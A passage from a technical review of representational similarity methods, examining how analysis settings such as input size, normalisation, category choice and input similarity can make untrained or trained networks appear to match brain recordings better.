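*Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of Visual Activity in the Brain* (Truzzi and Cusack, 2020) used RSA to compare networks with brain scans of 15 adults who saw 92 images. It studied the inferior temporal cortex (IT), a late visual area involved in recognising objects. A modified version of the convolutional network AlexNet matched IT better overall with random weights than the standard AlexNet did after training. Training improved the standard design's match but worsened the modified one's. Only the modified design used batch normalisation, so its untrained version may have had the default normalisation statistics described earlier.

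Other reports compare how well networks predict brain responses. Cadena, Sinz and colleagues (2019), in *How well do deep neural networks trained on object recognition characterize the mouse visual system?*, found that a network with random weights predicted responses in mouse visual cortex as well as the trained version did. ScienceBlog's *Brain-Like AI Emerges Without Training Data in New Study* describes work by Kazemian, Elmoznino and Bonner in which very wide untrained networks predicted monkey and human brain responses nearly as well as trained ones. Farahat summarises a study in which the best random networks were only slightly worse than their trained counterpart.

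Kuhn and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Neural Architecture Search Reveals Hierarchical Entailment*, searched for architectures that match the brain without training. The networks they found matched the brain better than trained classifiers did under both regression and RSA. But this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of learning, because only the untrained networks were selected for brain similarity.

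Other studies have found that trained networks match visual cortex better. Laskar, Sanchez Giraldo and Schwartz (2018), in *Correspondence of Deep Neural Networks and the Brain for Visual Textures*, found that random weights gave a worse fit to V2, the second visual area. Storrs and colleagues (2021), in *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human Inferior Temporal Cortex Well, After Training and Fitting*, found that trained networks accounted for 57% more of the explainable variance in human inferior temporal cortex than untrained ones.

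Few of these studies concern human V1, the first visual area. Leutenegger cites a second version of Truzzi and Cusack's work, *Can visual object representations in the human brain be modelled*, as a report about V1, but it is also about inferior temporal cortex (IT).

### The original claim

Leutenegger (2026), in *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution*, used brain scans of three people looking at 720 photographs of objects from the THINGS collection. He trained a small three-block convolutional network on 8,000 images of 32 by 32 pixels, using several learning rules and five sets of starting weights. The network classified 75% of new images correctly when trained with backpropagation, the standard rule, and 10% when untrained, which is chance for ten categories. "The trained network" below means the one trained with backpropagation.

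To compare the networks with V1, he resized the photographs to 224 pixels, a common size for such comparisons. He read the output of the first block, averaged each of its 32 channels over all positions and computed RSA with correlation distance. The untrained network scored 0.053 and the trained one 0.022.

From here on, "the gap" means the untrained network's score minus the trained network's. In a second set of networks with the same design and training, the gap was +0.030 (95% interval 0.018 to 0.042). This is the baseline for all the changes of setting below.

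### Input size

The photographs were seven times as wide as the images the network had learned from, so Leutenegger repeated the comparison at six sizes. The gap between the networks' scores (untrained minus trained) was −0.001 at 32 pixels, +0.018 at 96 pixels and +0.030 at 224 pixels. Most of the change came from the trained network, whose score fell from 0.046 to 0.023, while the untrained network's score rose from 0.045 to 0.053.

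A ResNet-50 and a small transformer, both trained on 224-pixel images, also matched V1 better when the photographs were smaller. As the photographs grew to 224 pixels, the ResNet-50's score fell from 0.031 to 0.023 and the transformer's from 0.056 to 0.037. This counts against the obvious explanation that a network does best at the size it was trained on.

Larger photographs contain fine detail that the small network may never have learned to handle, but the gap appears without it. Leutenegger shrank every photograph to 32 pixels and enlarged it again, so that the input grew without gaining detail. The gap was +0.032 at 64 pixels and +0.035 at 224, slightly larger than with full detail. However, the enlarged photographs are smoother than natural ones of the same size, so the test doesn't show which property of a large input lowers the trained network's score.

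Input size also determines how much of the scene a unit responds to. A 3-by-3-pixel filter covers about 9% of the width of a 32-pixel image but only 1.3% of a 224-pixel one. An analyst could choose the size at which the units cover about as much of the scene as the brain cells do, as Laskar and colleagues did, so that the choice doesn't depend on the score.

The result at 32 pixels also depends on the layer. When Leutenegger used whichever layer of each network matched V1 best, the gap was +0.011 at 32 pixels and +0.042 at 224. The best layer was the second block for the untrained network and the first for the trained one, so using the first block for both had favoured the trained network.

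At this stage, input size looked like the confound. It also seemed to explain why training appeared to harm the network's match with V1. At 224 pixels, the match fell from 0.053 to 0.012 after one pass through the training images and recovered only to 0.023. At 32 pixels, the same network's match was about the same after training as before.

### Standardising the units

Leutenegger then standardised each of the 32 channel averages across the 720 photographs before computing correlation distances. The gap at 224 pixels changed from +0.030 to −0.011, with an interval from −0.017 to −0.005, so the trained network now scored higher.

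This change also removed the dependence on input size. With standardised units, the gap was −0.012 at 32 pixels, and its increase between 32 and 224 pixels fell from 0.031 to 0.002. Evaluating every network at its training size, which had seemed a sensible remedy, would have removed the untrained network's advantage without revealing that the advantage depended on the scaling of the units.

Leutenegger added notes to both earlier papers, stating that their main results were not robust to the choice of analysis. Input size can still matter in other networks. He also tested six standard architectures with weights trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. For five of them, the gap changed when the input grew from 224 to 448 pixels, and standardising the units did not halve the change in any of them.

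### Thirty-six combinations of settings

To see how the settings act together, Leutenegger combined four treatments of the network's units, three distances and three treatments of the voxels. He left the units unchanged, centred them, divided them by their standard deviation, or both centred and divided them. The distances were correlation, cosine and Euclidean. He left the voxels as in the original analysis, or centred or standardised them across the 720 photographs.

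This gives 36 combinations but only 28 distinct analyses, because centring has no effect on Euclidean distances. In 5 of the 28, the interval for the gap lay above zero, favouring the untrained network. In 9 it lay below zero, and in 14 it included zero.

Counting all 36 combinations appears to reverse the conclusion, with 13 favouring the untrained network and 9 the trained one. This happens because each Euclidean result is counted two or four times. Even the 28 analyses are not independent, because they use the same photographs, people and networks.

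The five analyses that favour the untrained network are the original one and the four with Euclidean distance. The original was also the only combination in which the gap grew strongly with input size. Changing any one of its three settings reduced the gap, to +0.004 with centred units, +0.003 with cosine distance and +0.005 with centred voxels.

Results for the lateral occipital complex (LOC), an area that responds to objects, were much more stable. The trained network scored higher in all 36 combinations, and the interval excluded zero in 20 of them. Euclidean distance was again the exception, with no intervals that excluded zero.

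### A ridge readout on four grids

Leutenegger also compared the networks using the ridge readout described earlier. Before fitting it, he averaged the first block's feature maps within the cells of a grid, which let him vary how much position information the readout received. The scores below are averages over the three people.

| Grid | Activations per image | Trained network's score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
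| 1 by 1 | 32 | 0.064 | −0.021 |
| 2 by 2 | 128 | 0.070 | −0.035 |
| 4 by 4 | 512 | 0.086 | −0.043 |
| 8 by 8 | 2,048 | 0.088 | −0.045 |

The trained network led at every grid size and for all five sets of starting weights. A grid of one cell is global average pooling, so the readout used the same 32 numbers per image as RSA. Pooling therefore can't explain why RSA favoured the untrained network. Pooling did shrink the trained network's lead under ridge, which was about twice as large on the finer grids.

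A finer grid also gives the regression more activations. To separate the two effects, Leutenegger shuffled the grid cells differently for every image, which keeps the number of activations the same. On the two finest grids, both networks then scored lower in all three people. Position therefore improved the predictions, at least for the one set of starting weights he tested.

He planned this analysis in advance, but had already seen some of its results for all three people. The planned test could only confirm an advantage for the untrained network, so the trained network's lead was observed consistently but not tested as a prediction.

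The two methods also disagreed in one person when they used the same voxels and the same averaged channels. The gap was +0.028 under RSA and −0.029 under ridge. The choice of voxels therefore did not cause the disagreement, and splitting the images differently for the regression did not resolve it either.

### A second data set

Leutenegger used the 515 images that all eight people in the Natural Scenes Dataset (NSD) saw three times while being scanned. The NSD documentation recommends standardising each voxel within each scanning session. With this standardisation, 13 of the 28 analyses favoured the trained network, none favoured the untrained one and 15 favoured neither. The trained network also led under ridge regression in all eight people, by 0.017 with one cell, 0.054 on the 4 by 4 grid and 0.070 on the 8 by 8 grid.

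The THINGS analysis had instead standardised each voxel over the whole experiment. Leutenegger suspected that this difference produced the untrained networks' advantage, and predicted that the advantage would appear in NSD if he left the voxels unnormalised. He recorded the prediction before downloading the unnormalised responses. The table shows the gap under the original RSA settings, using responses to single presentations of each image.

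| Images | Raw responses | Standardised over the whole experiment | Standardised within session |
|---|---|---|---|
| THINGS, 720 photographs from one session | +0.100 | +0.030 | +0.005 |
| THINGS, 100 test images spread over 12 sessions | +0.078 | 0.000 | −0.007 |
| NSD, 515 images spread over 30 sessions | +0.116 | −0.012 | −0.012 |

The prediction was correct. The gap with raw responses was +0.116, and it was positive in all eight people. Averaging the three presentations of each image raised the gap to +0.166, so measurement noise did not cause it.

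The middle column shows that the same normalisation can affect different sets of images differently. Standardising over the whole experiment left the 720 photographs with a shared voxel profile because they all came from one session. For images spread over many sessions, the session means largely cancelled.

Leutenegger confirmed this by removing the session's average profile from the THINGS responses, which reduced the gap from +0.030 to +0.005. Removing only the differences between runs, the shorter blocks within a session, gave a gap of +0.035.

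The treatment of the network's units also matters. With raw responses but standardised units, the gap was +0.002 for the 720 THINGS photographs and −0.004 in NSD. The untrained network's advantage therefore required both a shared profile in the voxels and uncentred units in the network. Even with raw responses, the original combination was the only one of the 28 analyses in NSD that favoured the untrained network.

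### How a shared profile favours the untrained network

For each image $i$, Leutenegger measured a response amplitude $g_i$, the cosine between its voxel pattern and the average pattern over all images. When the patterns share a strong profile, the correlation distance between two images depends mainly on their amplitudes:

$$A_{ij} = 2 - g_i - g_j = (1-g_i) + (1-g_j)$$

Apart from the subtraction of each pattern's own mean, this matches the sum derived earlier for large offsets, which has one term per input. With raw V1 responses, an image's amplitude was related to its contrast energy, a measure of how strongly its brightness varies from place to place.

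With raw NSD responses, the brain's RDM had a rank correlation of 0.88 with its table of amplitudes $A$. After normalisation within sessions, the correlation fell to 0.07. Leutenegger built the same kind of table for each network from its 32 channel averages. The correlation between the network's RDM and its amplitude table was 0.56 for the untrained network and 0.21 for the trained one.

The untrained network's amplitudes matched the brain's about as well as the trained network's did, with correlations of 0.189 and 0.187. The RSA scores differed because amplitude accounted for more of the untrained network's RDM. If the brain's RDM consisted only of amplitude, a network whose RDM also consisted only of amplitude would score about 0.19. A network with the same amplitudes whose RDM also contained a lot of other structure would score lower, even if that structure were useful for recognising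 objects.

As a rough check, multiplying the three correlations for each network gives 0.094 for the untrained network and 0.034 for the trained one. That gap of 0.06 is about half of the observed +0.116. The rest would have to come from overlaps involving the other structure in the RDMs. Leutenegger removed these overlaps along with the amplitudes by regressing the ranks in each RDM on those in its own amplitude table and correlating the residuals. The gap then fell to −0.009 and was not positive in any of the eight people.

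The networks' RDMs differ in this way because the untrained network's channels vary less relative to their means. In THINGS, the squared channel means made up 71% of the average squared activation in the untrained network and 64% in the trained one. Across the ten networks, those with a higher share tended to have RDMs more dominated by amplitude.

It is unclear how cosine distance fits this account. Cosine distance is also affected by a profile shared by all patterns, but in THINGS it gave a gap of only +0.003 under otherwise identical settings.

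### Why the shared profile does not affect the ridge readout

A profile shared by all images adds a constant $c_v$ to every response of voxel $v$. The readout fits a separate intercept for each voxel, so its predictions for that voxel also shift by $c_v$. The score is the correlation across images between predicted and measured responses, computed separately for each voxel, so adding a constant to both does not change it. The readout also standardises the network's units before fitting, which removes their means.

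Correlation distance, by contrast, is a correlation across voxels, so constants that differ between voxels do affect it, as shown earlier.

Ridge measures how well a network's activations predict each voxel after reweighting, while RSA measures whether the network's own distances resemble the brain's, so this immunity doesn't make ridge the correct method and RSA the wrong one. Neuroscientists who keep a brain area's average profile would need to say so when they state their claim, because most of the untrained network's advantage under correlation distance disappears when the profile is removed.

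### Brightness and contrast as baselines

Both networks are poor models of V1 in these data. Leutenegger replaced the network with each photograph's average brightness and used the difference in brightness as the distance between two photographs. Brightness alone scored 0.054 in THINGS, about the same as the untrained network's 0.053. When he removed the effect of brightness from both RDMs, the untrained network's score fell by half, to 0.026.

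To judge how high a score could be, he compared each person's RDM with the average RDM of the other two. The correlation averaged 0.051, so brightness alone matched V1 about as well as other people's V1 did. This makes it hard to show that one network matches V1 better than another.

The brightness result also depends on the data and their normalisation. For the 720 THINGS photographs, the brightness score was 104% of the agreement between people. It fell to 63% when he centred the voxels within each run, and it was 7% in NSD. Agreement between people was much higher in NSD, at 0.516 for averaged presentations, but the networks reached only 10 to 15% of it.

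The baseline for the ridge readout used two maps per image, one of brightness and one of local contrast, averaged on the same grids. It predicted V1 better than every network at every grid size in both data sets. With a single grid cell in THINGS, the baseline scored 0.081 using two numbers per image, while the trained network scored 0.064 using 32. On the 4 by 4 grid in NSD, the baseline scored 0.417, the trained network 0.395 and the untrained one 0.342. In an object-selective area, however, the baseline did worse than both networks.

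Adding the trained network's activations to the maps on the 4 by 4 grid in THINGS lowered the score from 0.106 to 0.090. The drop doesn't prove that the network contains nothing beyond brightness and contrast, because the regression applied one penalty to both groups of inputs. Leutenegger tried a version with separate penalties, but it failed a check he had set in advance, so he did not interpret the result.

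### Failed predictions and unexplained effects

Leutenegger recorded 88 predictions before running the analyses that tested them, and 24 failed. He had expected the untrained network to match the brain's amplitudes better in at least six of the eight people in NSD, but it did so in only five, and this failure changed the explanation. He then examined how strongly amplitude dominated each RDM, and the predictions for that analysis held. He made each set of predictions after the results of earlier steps were in, so the successes are not fully independent confirmation.

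Another failed prediction shows the risk of relying on a few people. In the first person from NSD, the untrained network led by 0.013 under Euclidean distance. Leutenegger predicted the same for the other seven, but the trained network led by 0.011 on average across them, and the untrained network led in only one.

The datasets include too few people to generalise from. THINGS has three, one with a weak signal, and the intervals reflect variation between images, not people. Most of the detailed results also come from one small network design, but the six ImageNet architectures support the main conclusion. In NSD, the trained version of each matched V1 better than the untrained version under the original RSA settings with standard normalisation.

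The largest unexplained effect is the untrained network's lead under Euclidean distance in THINGS. This lead was 0.023 whether the voxels were raw, standardised over the experiment or standardised within the session. A shared profile can't be the cause, because it cancels when one pattern is subtracted from another. The proposed mechanism therefore explains only one of the five analyses that favoured the untrained network. The Euclidean lead did not appear in NSD, so it may be specific to the THINGS photographs or scans.

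Some of the gap in THINGS also remained after Leutenegger removed the amplitudes from both RDMs. With raw responses, the remaining gap was +0.021 for the 720 photographs and +0.051 for the test images averaged over 12 presentations. In NSD, the correlation between amplitude and contrast energy was +0.26 with raw responses and −0.25 after normalisation within sessions, so amplitude is not a fixed property of how V1 responds to an image.

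The mechanism doesn't apply to the earlier reports that rely on fitted predictions, such as those on mouse cortex and on very wide networks, because a shared profile does not affect those predictions. It is more likely to affect Truzzi and Cusack's result, since they used RSA, but Leutenegger did not re-analyse their data.

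## Which inputs are compared, and how they are grouped

Pooling over positions or tokens gives each input, such as a photograph or a spoken vowel, one row. Many analysts then pool again, over inputs, so a row may represent a single input or an average of several. Neuroscientists often average the responses to repeated presentations of a stimulus, and researchers studying object classes or speech sounds often average over all inputs that share a label, such as "dog". The analyst decides which inputs to include and how to group them before computing any distance.

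### What averaging over inputs removes

Suppose the variance between the centres of the categories is $B$ and the variance within a category is $W$. If each row averages $R$ independent inputs from one category, the share of the variance that lies between categories is

$$\frac{B}{B + W/R}$$

If categories account for a fifth of the variance among single inputs, they account for 96% of the variance among averages of 100 inputs from the same category. The similarity score then depends almost entirely on how the two systems arrange the categories rather than the inputs within them.

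Averaging responses by category can hide most of what differs between two networks, making them look more alike than they do on single images. *Individual differences among deep neural network models* compares networks that are identical except for their starting weights, and finds that they differ largely in how they represent individual members of a category, rather than in the category centres.

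Averaging can also bring out agreement that is hard to see in single inputs. He and colleagues, who found that averaging several captions of a picture raised alignment, also generated up to 15 images for each caption and averaged the vision model's vectors. Alignment rose as they averaged more images, up to about seven, again only when captions and images matched. The higher score reflects what the images for one caption have in common, so it is not evidence that the models agree better about any single image.

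### Vowels as an external reference

Showing that a grouping makes a score wrong, and not just different, requires knowing the right arrangement of the inputs. Khaous and Wisniewski chose vowels because phoneticians have measured their arrangement since the 1950s. The sound of a vowel depends mainly on two resonances of the vocal tract, called formants, which vary with the height and backness of the tongue. Standard signal processing can extract them from a recording without using any of the models under test. Khaous and Wisniewski used the distances between vowel categories on the plane of these two formants as a reference RDM.

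The recordings contain read speech in 15 languages with 5 to 28 vowel categories. For each vowel in a recording, the team averaged a model's activations over the vowel's duration, then averaged over all vowels with the same label. For the reference, they took the median of each formant. They scored the match between model and reference with RSA, using cosine distance for the model and Euclidean distance for the formants.

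| Representations | Median score over the languages |
|---|---|
| The reference compared with itself | 0.99997 |
| Eight trained speech and audio models | 0.900 |
| Three spectral descriptions of the sound, without learning | 0.854 |
| Four codecs (networks trained to compress sound) | 0.842 |
| Raw values of four formants | 0.757 |
| Nine speech networks with random weights | 0.502 |
| A vision model given pictures of the sound, at two frame rates | 0.330 |

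The scale runs from the random networks' score to the self-comparison's, a range of about 0.498. The trained models' lead of 0.047 over the spectral descriptions is 9.4% of that range. Raw formants score 0.757 even though the reference is derived from two of them, probably because the reference rescales its formants and does not use cosine distance. The choice of scaling and distance can therefore lower a representation's score by several times the lead that the study was designed to measure.

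### Which categories, and how many

The English recordings have 28 categories, enough for Khaous and Wisniewski to draw 500 random subsets at each of several sizes. For each subset, they computed the gap between HuBERT, a speech model that learns from audio without labels, and one of the spectral descriptions.

| Categories in the subset | Mean gap | Standard deviation across subsets |
|---|---|---|
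| 5 | 0.055 | 0.144 |
| 7 | 0.054 | 0.082 |
| 12 | 0.059 | 0.047 |
| 15 | 0.058 | 0.037 |
| 20 | 0.058 | 0.023 |
| 28 | 0.059 | – |

The mean gap between HuBERT and the spectral description changes by only 0.005 between 5 and 28 categories. But two analysts who each picked five categories at random would report gaps that differ by 0.146 on average, more than twice the 0.0545 effect they are trying to measure. Many would find the spectral description ahead of HuBERT.

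Khaous and Wisniewski conclude that the choice of categories matters but their number does not. This is true of the average gap, but an analyst has only one subset, and its result can be much further from the average when the subset is small. Five categories give only ten distances to correlate. Part of the decline in the last column is also due to overlap between subsets, since two random sets of 20 categories out of 28 share about 14, while two sets of five share about one.

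The problem seems to affect mainly comparisons that use a few averaged rows. Khaous and Wisniewski predicted that the spread between subsets would become negligible without averaging the vowels into categories, and they report that this part of their prediction held.

A phonetician would not choose categories at random, so the team also considered only the subsets spread about as widely over the vowel plane as the inventories of real languages. The standard deviation for five categories fell from 0.144 to 0.113, which is still twice the effect. Four statistics describing how well a subset covers the plane explained only a tenth of the variance in the gap, so neither the size nor the spread of a set can replace a list of its members.

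Each subset of inputs has its own correct reference distances, so an analyst who compares five vowels may be right about those five. The choice of vowels becomes a confound when the analyst claims the result holds for English vowels in general.

### Merging categories and discarding inputs

The 28 English categories are those of the alignment software that located the vowels. The team also built a coarser scheme of 12 from the word groups that linguists use to compare English accents, and it is just as defensible. Merging the 28 categories into 12 raised every score, by 0.077 on average, but it favoured weak representations. The six weakest gained 0.123 and the six strongest only 0.028. A strong trained model's lead over its random counterparts fell from 0.317 to 0.224. High scores have less room to rise, which may explain part of this pattern.

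Researchers also routinely discard very short vowels because their formant estimates are unreliable. Khaous and Wisniewski varied the minimum duration from 0 to 100 milliseconds for eight of the representations. The spectral description was ahead only in Polish, where its lead shrank from 0.047 to 0.002.

How much the filter changed the mix of categories was a poor predictor of its differential effect, with a correlation of only 0.12 across the 15 languages. The filter removed the most from Russian, but three other languages had larger differential effects. An analyst therefore has to repeat the comparison with different thresholds to learn what the filter does.

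Using a mean for the models and a median for the formants made little difference. The team expected that taking medians on both sides would narrow the trained models' lead, because the spectral descriptions have more outliers and should benefit more. Instead, the trained models' score fell by 0.007 and the spectral descriptions' by 0.011, so the lead widened by 0.004, under 1% of the scale. Using the same statistic on both sides does not treat them alike, because a median of formants and a median of activations discount different recordings. Unequal treatment can still seriously distort results. An earlier pooling mismatch in the same project inflated an effect in one language to four times its true size, and that effect was the motivating result of a draft for six weeks.

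### Which rankings survive

The order of the models is more stable than the gaps between them. The table gives the rank correlation between the model orders from two versions of the English analysis.

| What differs between the versions | All 27 representations | The 16 trained and spectral ones |
|---|---|---|
| Two random sets of 20 categories | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| Two random sets of 14 categories | 0.93 | 0.84 |
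| RSA or Procrustes distance | 0.87 | 0.64 |
| Two random sets of 5 categories | 0.54 | 0.31 |

With 14 or more categories, changing the measure alters the ranking more than changing the categories does. The choice of categories matters more only for very small sets, but these are common. In the recordings, Spanish has five vowel categories, Mandarin seven and Polish eight. The paper's title, *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, is therefore too strong a claim about rankings.

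It is also not fully established that the choice of subset affects the size of the trained models' lead more than the duration threshold does. With 14 categories, moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of the random subsets shifted the lead by 10.7% of the scale. The duration threshold shifted it by 8.6%, with a 95% interval from −4.1% to 21.1%, so the threshold's true effect could be larger.

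Rankings of languages are much less stable. When the team changed the distance rule, the order of the languages by median score correlated at only 0.43 with the original order. When they ranked the languages by how far a trained model outscored a spectral description, changing the distance rule or the duration threshold gave an order that correlated at about 0.5 with the original. Claims that a speech model represents one language better than another may therefore depend on settings that papers seldom report.

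Spectral descriptions have only one layer, while most of the trained models have 13 or 25 to search over. Khaous and Wisniewski estimate that this search produced 46% of the trained models' typical lead. They found the same problem with pictures of simple shapes, for which the true arrangement is known exactly. The image network ResNet-50 averaged 0.731 when they used its best layer for each test, compared with 0.693 for raw pixels, but only 0.605 when they chose the layer by leave-one-out.

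### Similarity inherited from the inputs

Even with a fixed set of inputs, two networks can look alike because both preserve similarities that the inputs already had. Two pictures with nearly the same pixels tend to produce similar activations in any network, including one with random weights. Let $x$ and $y$ be two pictures written as rows of pixel values, and let $W$ be a layer of $d$ units whose weights are independent, with mean 0 and variance $1/d$. Then

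$$\mathbb{E}\big[(xW)(yW)^\top\big] = xy^\top$$

In a wide layer, the actual inner product is close to this average, so unrelated random networks can have a high CKA even after the correction for chance described earlier.

Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, proposed removing it by regression. Let $K$ be a layer's table of inner products between inputs and $K_0$ the same table computed from the raw inputs. They subtract the multiple of $K_0$ that fits $K$ best:

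$$\tilde K = K - \hat\alpha K_0, \qquad \hat\alpha = \frac{\langle K_0, K\rangle}{\|K_0\|_F^2}$$

After doing this for both networks, they set any negative eigenvalues of the two tables to zero, rescale, and compute CKA on the result. For RSA, they apply the same subtraction to tables of distances.

Their first example uses 20 small pictures and the first layer of ResNet-18. Two networks with heavy random noise added to their weights had a CKA of 0.99, while a trained network and a version of it with further training on similar pictures had a CKA of 0.95. The correction lowered the scores to 0.43 and 0.72, so the trained pair scored higher, as one would expect. With only 20 pictures, a high chance baseline could also have contributed to the 0.99.

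In a larger test, Cui and colleagues compared a network trained on ImageNet with 50 networks trained on a smaller picture collection, and measured the share of pairs that scored clearly above pairs of random networks. Averaged over eight blocks of layers, the correction raised this share from 24% to 50% for CKA and from 2% to 25% for RSA. The improvement for CKA was smaller, from 41% to 51%, when the team made the random networks by shuffling trained weights instead of adding noise. In the last four blocks, almost no pairs scored clearly above the random networks, with or without the correction.

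The correction helped most when the scores came from different inputs. The team trained copies of one language model further on English, Spanish, Polish or Russian, and compared each copy with the original on texts in the copy's language. They expected the copies to differ more from the original when their language was less like English. The rank correlation with language similarity was −0.23 for ordinary CKA and 0.72 for corrected CKA. When every score used the same pictures, the correction made almost no difference. In a test of whether similar networks are also similarly accurate on distorted pictures, it changed the correlation from 0.139 to 0.145. This makes sense because the similarities among the pictures are the same for every network, so they affect all the scores in much the same way.

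The main objection to the correction is that preserving the similarity of inputs may be desirable. A good model of early vision, for instance, should respond similarly to pictures with similar patterns of light and dark. If two networks preserve the similarities between pixels exactly, the subtraction leaves two tables of zeros, and the corrected CKA is undefined even though the networks' similarities match perfectly. Cui and colleagues accept that input similarity can be worth keeping in some neuroscience applications. Their corrected score measures only whether two networks change the similarities between inputs in the same way.

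### Planted features

The correction also covers only the kind of input similarity that the analyst puts into $K_0$. Two systems can respond to different properties of the pictures and still produce similar patterns of distances between them, if those properties vary together. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) deliberately created such cases in *The pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using representational similarity analysis*. They trained one network on ordinary pictures from ten classes, and other networks on the same pictures with one pixel altered at a position that indicated the class. These other networks learned only the pixel, classifying perfectly when it was present and at chance when it was absent.

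In one version, the team placed the pixels so that classes far apart in the first network also had pixels far apart in the picture. In this version, the RSA score between the two networks on pictures with the pixel was about as high as between two normally trained networks. The score was much lower when the pixel positions were unrelated to the first network's distances, and it was low in every version when the pictures lacked the pixel.

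In a similar experiment, a network that relied entirely on small planted patches matched recordings from macaque inferior temporal cortex as well as a network trained on natural pictures did. For human scans, the team placed the pixels according to the natural hierarchy of the categories rather than the brain data, with animate things near one another and away from inanimate ones, and faces apart from bodies. The network again matched human cortex as well as a normally trained one did, and placing the pixels at random lowered the match.

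This is probably easier with few categories, as in the vowel study. Six categories have only 15 distances between them, and a single feature with a suitable layout can reproduce their order. A later version of the study, *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (2023), illustrates how the choice of categories can hide or expose the difference. The same two artificial systems have similar RDMs for birds and bicycles but dissimilar ones for dogs and aeroplanes.

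Dujmović and colleagues conclude that researchers are likely to mistake such matches for shared mechanisms. Their experiments show that this can happen, but did not measure how often ordinary picture sets contain a feature with the required layout. They also concede that the high scores are correct if a representation is defined purely by the relations between inputs. Researchers go wrong only when they infer from the scores that two systems use the same features.

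### Symmetric sets of inputs

The reverse can also happen: as noted earlier, symmetric inputs can give two equally good representations different RDMs. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth demonstrate this with four units that respond to a direction $\theta$ on a circle. The activation of unit $i$ is

$$h_i(\theta) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\cos(\theta - \theta_i)\big), \qquad \theta_i = 90^\circ (i-1) + \varphi$$

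The preferred directions $\theta_i$ lie 90 degrees apart, and the offset $\varphi$ rotates them all by the same angle. The inputs are the directions 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees.

With an offset of 0, each input activates one unit, so the four activation vectors are at right angles to each other. With an offset of 45 degrees, each input activates two units equally and shares one of them with each neighbouring input, so neighbours have a cosine similarity of 0.5. A linear readout recovers the direction perfectly in both cases, but the linear CKA between the two versions is only $\sqrt{2/3}$, about 0.82.

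The offset makes no difference to the task because the set of possible directions stays the same when the whole circle turns. Its effect on cosine similarity shrinks as units are added. If each unit responds to half the circle and the number of units $n$ is a multiple of four, the offset can change a cosine similarity by at most $\frac{2}{n}\tan\frac{\pi}{n}$, which is 0.5 for 4 units and 0.025 for 16. But training can bring the effect back. In one trained network with 15 units, the preferred directions gradually merged into four.

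An unlucky choice of test inputs can also hide or exaggerate the offset's effect, because the similarity between two directions that activate the same units does not depend on the offset.

To test this on images, Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth trained 1,000 small networks to reconstruct rotated copies of one handwritten character. Among networks with 15 active units, CKA fell steadily as the difference between their offsets grew, with a correlation of −0.91, while the reconstruction error was unrelated to the offset. Cui and colleagues' regression can't in general remove this effect. Turning the circle leaves the similarities between the inputs unchanged, so the method subtracts the same table of similarities from both networks and the difference between them remains.

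There is less evidence that this matters for large image models. CKA also varied with rotation in three pretrained models, but the team produced the offsets by relabelling the angles and did not show that the shifted representations would work equally well. Rotations are also rarely all equivalent in object recognition, since a 6 turned upside down is a 9. A researcher asking whether each unit responds to a single test direction needs a score that registers the offset, but that score would show a nonexistent difference to someone asking whether two networks hold the same information about direction.

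## Tests that show whether a difference comes from the settings

An analyst who finds that one model is closer to a reference than another can usually test whether the settings produced the gap. Most of the tests need no new networks. The analyst repeats the comparison after a change that should have a known effect, or after removing the suspected cause.

### Comparisons with a known answer

A network compared with itself should get a CKA of 1. The test is more useful if the analyst records the activations twice, with the inputs in different batches the second time. A score below 1 then reveals mistakes such as mismatched rows or batch normalisation left in training mode. A perfect score shows only that the processing steps are repeatable and were the same for both recordings.

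When two models are processed with different settings, the analyst can process one network both ways and compare the results. For example, the toy network with dogs and cats scored 0.58 against itself when only one copy was averaged over positions.

Rotating the activation matrix tests whether the result depends on individual units. Rotating it just before computing linear CKA must leave the score the same, or the code is wrong. Rotating it earlier, before clipping or standardising, may change the score even when the code is correct. If it does, the analyst needs a reason to treat single units as meaningful.

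Another test uses a copy of a model that computes the same outputs from different activations. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) gives several ways to make such a copy of a ReLU network. One is to multiply a unit's incoming weights by a positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number. Another is to duplicate a unit and halve the outgoing weights of both units. If such a copy of model A scores 0.08 lower against the reference than A does, a gap of 0.08 between A and another model is no evidence that the two compute different things.

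A difference between two models should be larger than the difference between two copies of one model trained from different random seeds. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, compared five pairs of BERT models that differed only in their seeds. Under PWCCA, layer 7 of one model was further from layer 7 of the other than from any layer of its own network. Linear CKA did better, with layer 7 closer to the other model's layer 7 than to layers 4 and 10 of its own network.

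These controls test the measure, but published claims are usually about how models rank. In *System Identification of Neural Systems*, Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023) replaced brain recordings with the activations of a known network and tested which of six architectures matched it best. The correct candidate usually had the same architecture as the target but a different random seed. Ridge regression ranked the wrong architecture first for several layers. For example, it matched some layers of ResNet18, which has no recurrent connections, to a recurrent network. CKA always ranked the correct architecture first, but sometimes by only a small margin, even when the candidate had the same weights as the target.

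Real data also contain noise. In *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, Avitan and Golan (2025) fitted 20 vision models to 4.5 million human judgments about which of three pictures is the odd one out. They then generated artificial judgments from one model, with as much variability as people show, and refitted all 20. Even with millions of judgments, the model that generated them predicted them best in fewer than 80% of simulations. The errors were systematic, with some models selected too often. Avitan and Golan also note that Kornblith and colleagues did not test their flexible measures on held-out data, so overfitting may explain why those measures matched layers so poorly.

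If a procedure can't identify the model that generated simulated data, an analyst has little basis for using it to rank models when the right one is unknown. Success on this test is harder to interpret because it depends on how the analyst simulated the data. In *No Universal Winner in Model Selection* (2025), whether regression or RSA picked the right model depended on how the simulated responses were generated.

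### One setting at a time, then every combination

Changing one setting while keeping the rest fixed can reveal a cause that other controls miss. Leutenegger had found that the untrained network's advantage in V1 remained after he controlled for pixel similarity. He did not discover that the advantage depended on image size until he varied the size.

This method can mislead when settings interact. Suppose two settings each have an original option (1) and an alternative (0), and $G_{11}$ is the gap with both original options. If the gap is 0.08 only in that case and 0 otherwise, changing either setting removes it, and each looks like the sole cause. If either original option is enough to produce the gap, changing one setting leaves it at 0.08, and both look harmless. The interaction separates these cases:

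$$I = G_{11} - G_{10} - G_{01} + G_{00}$$

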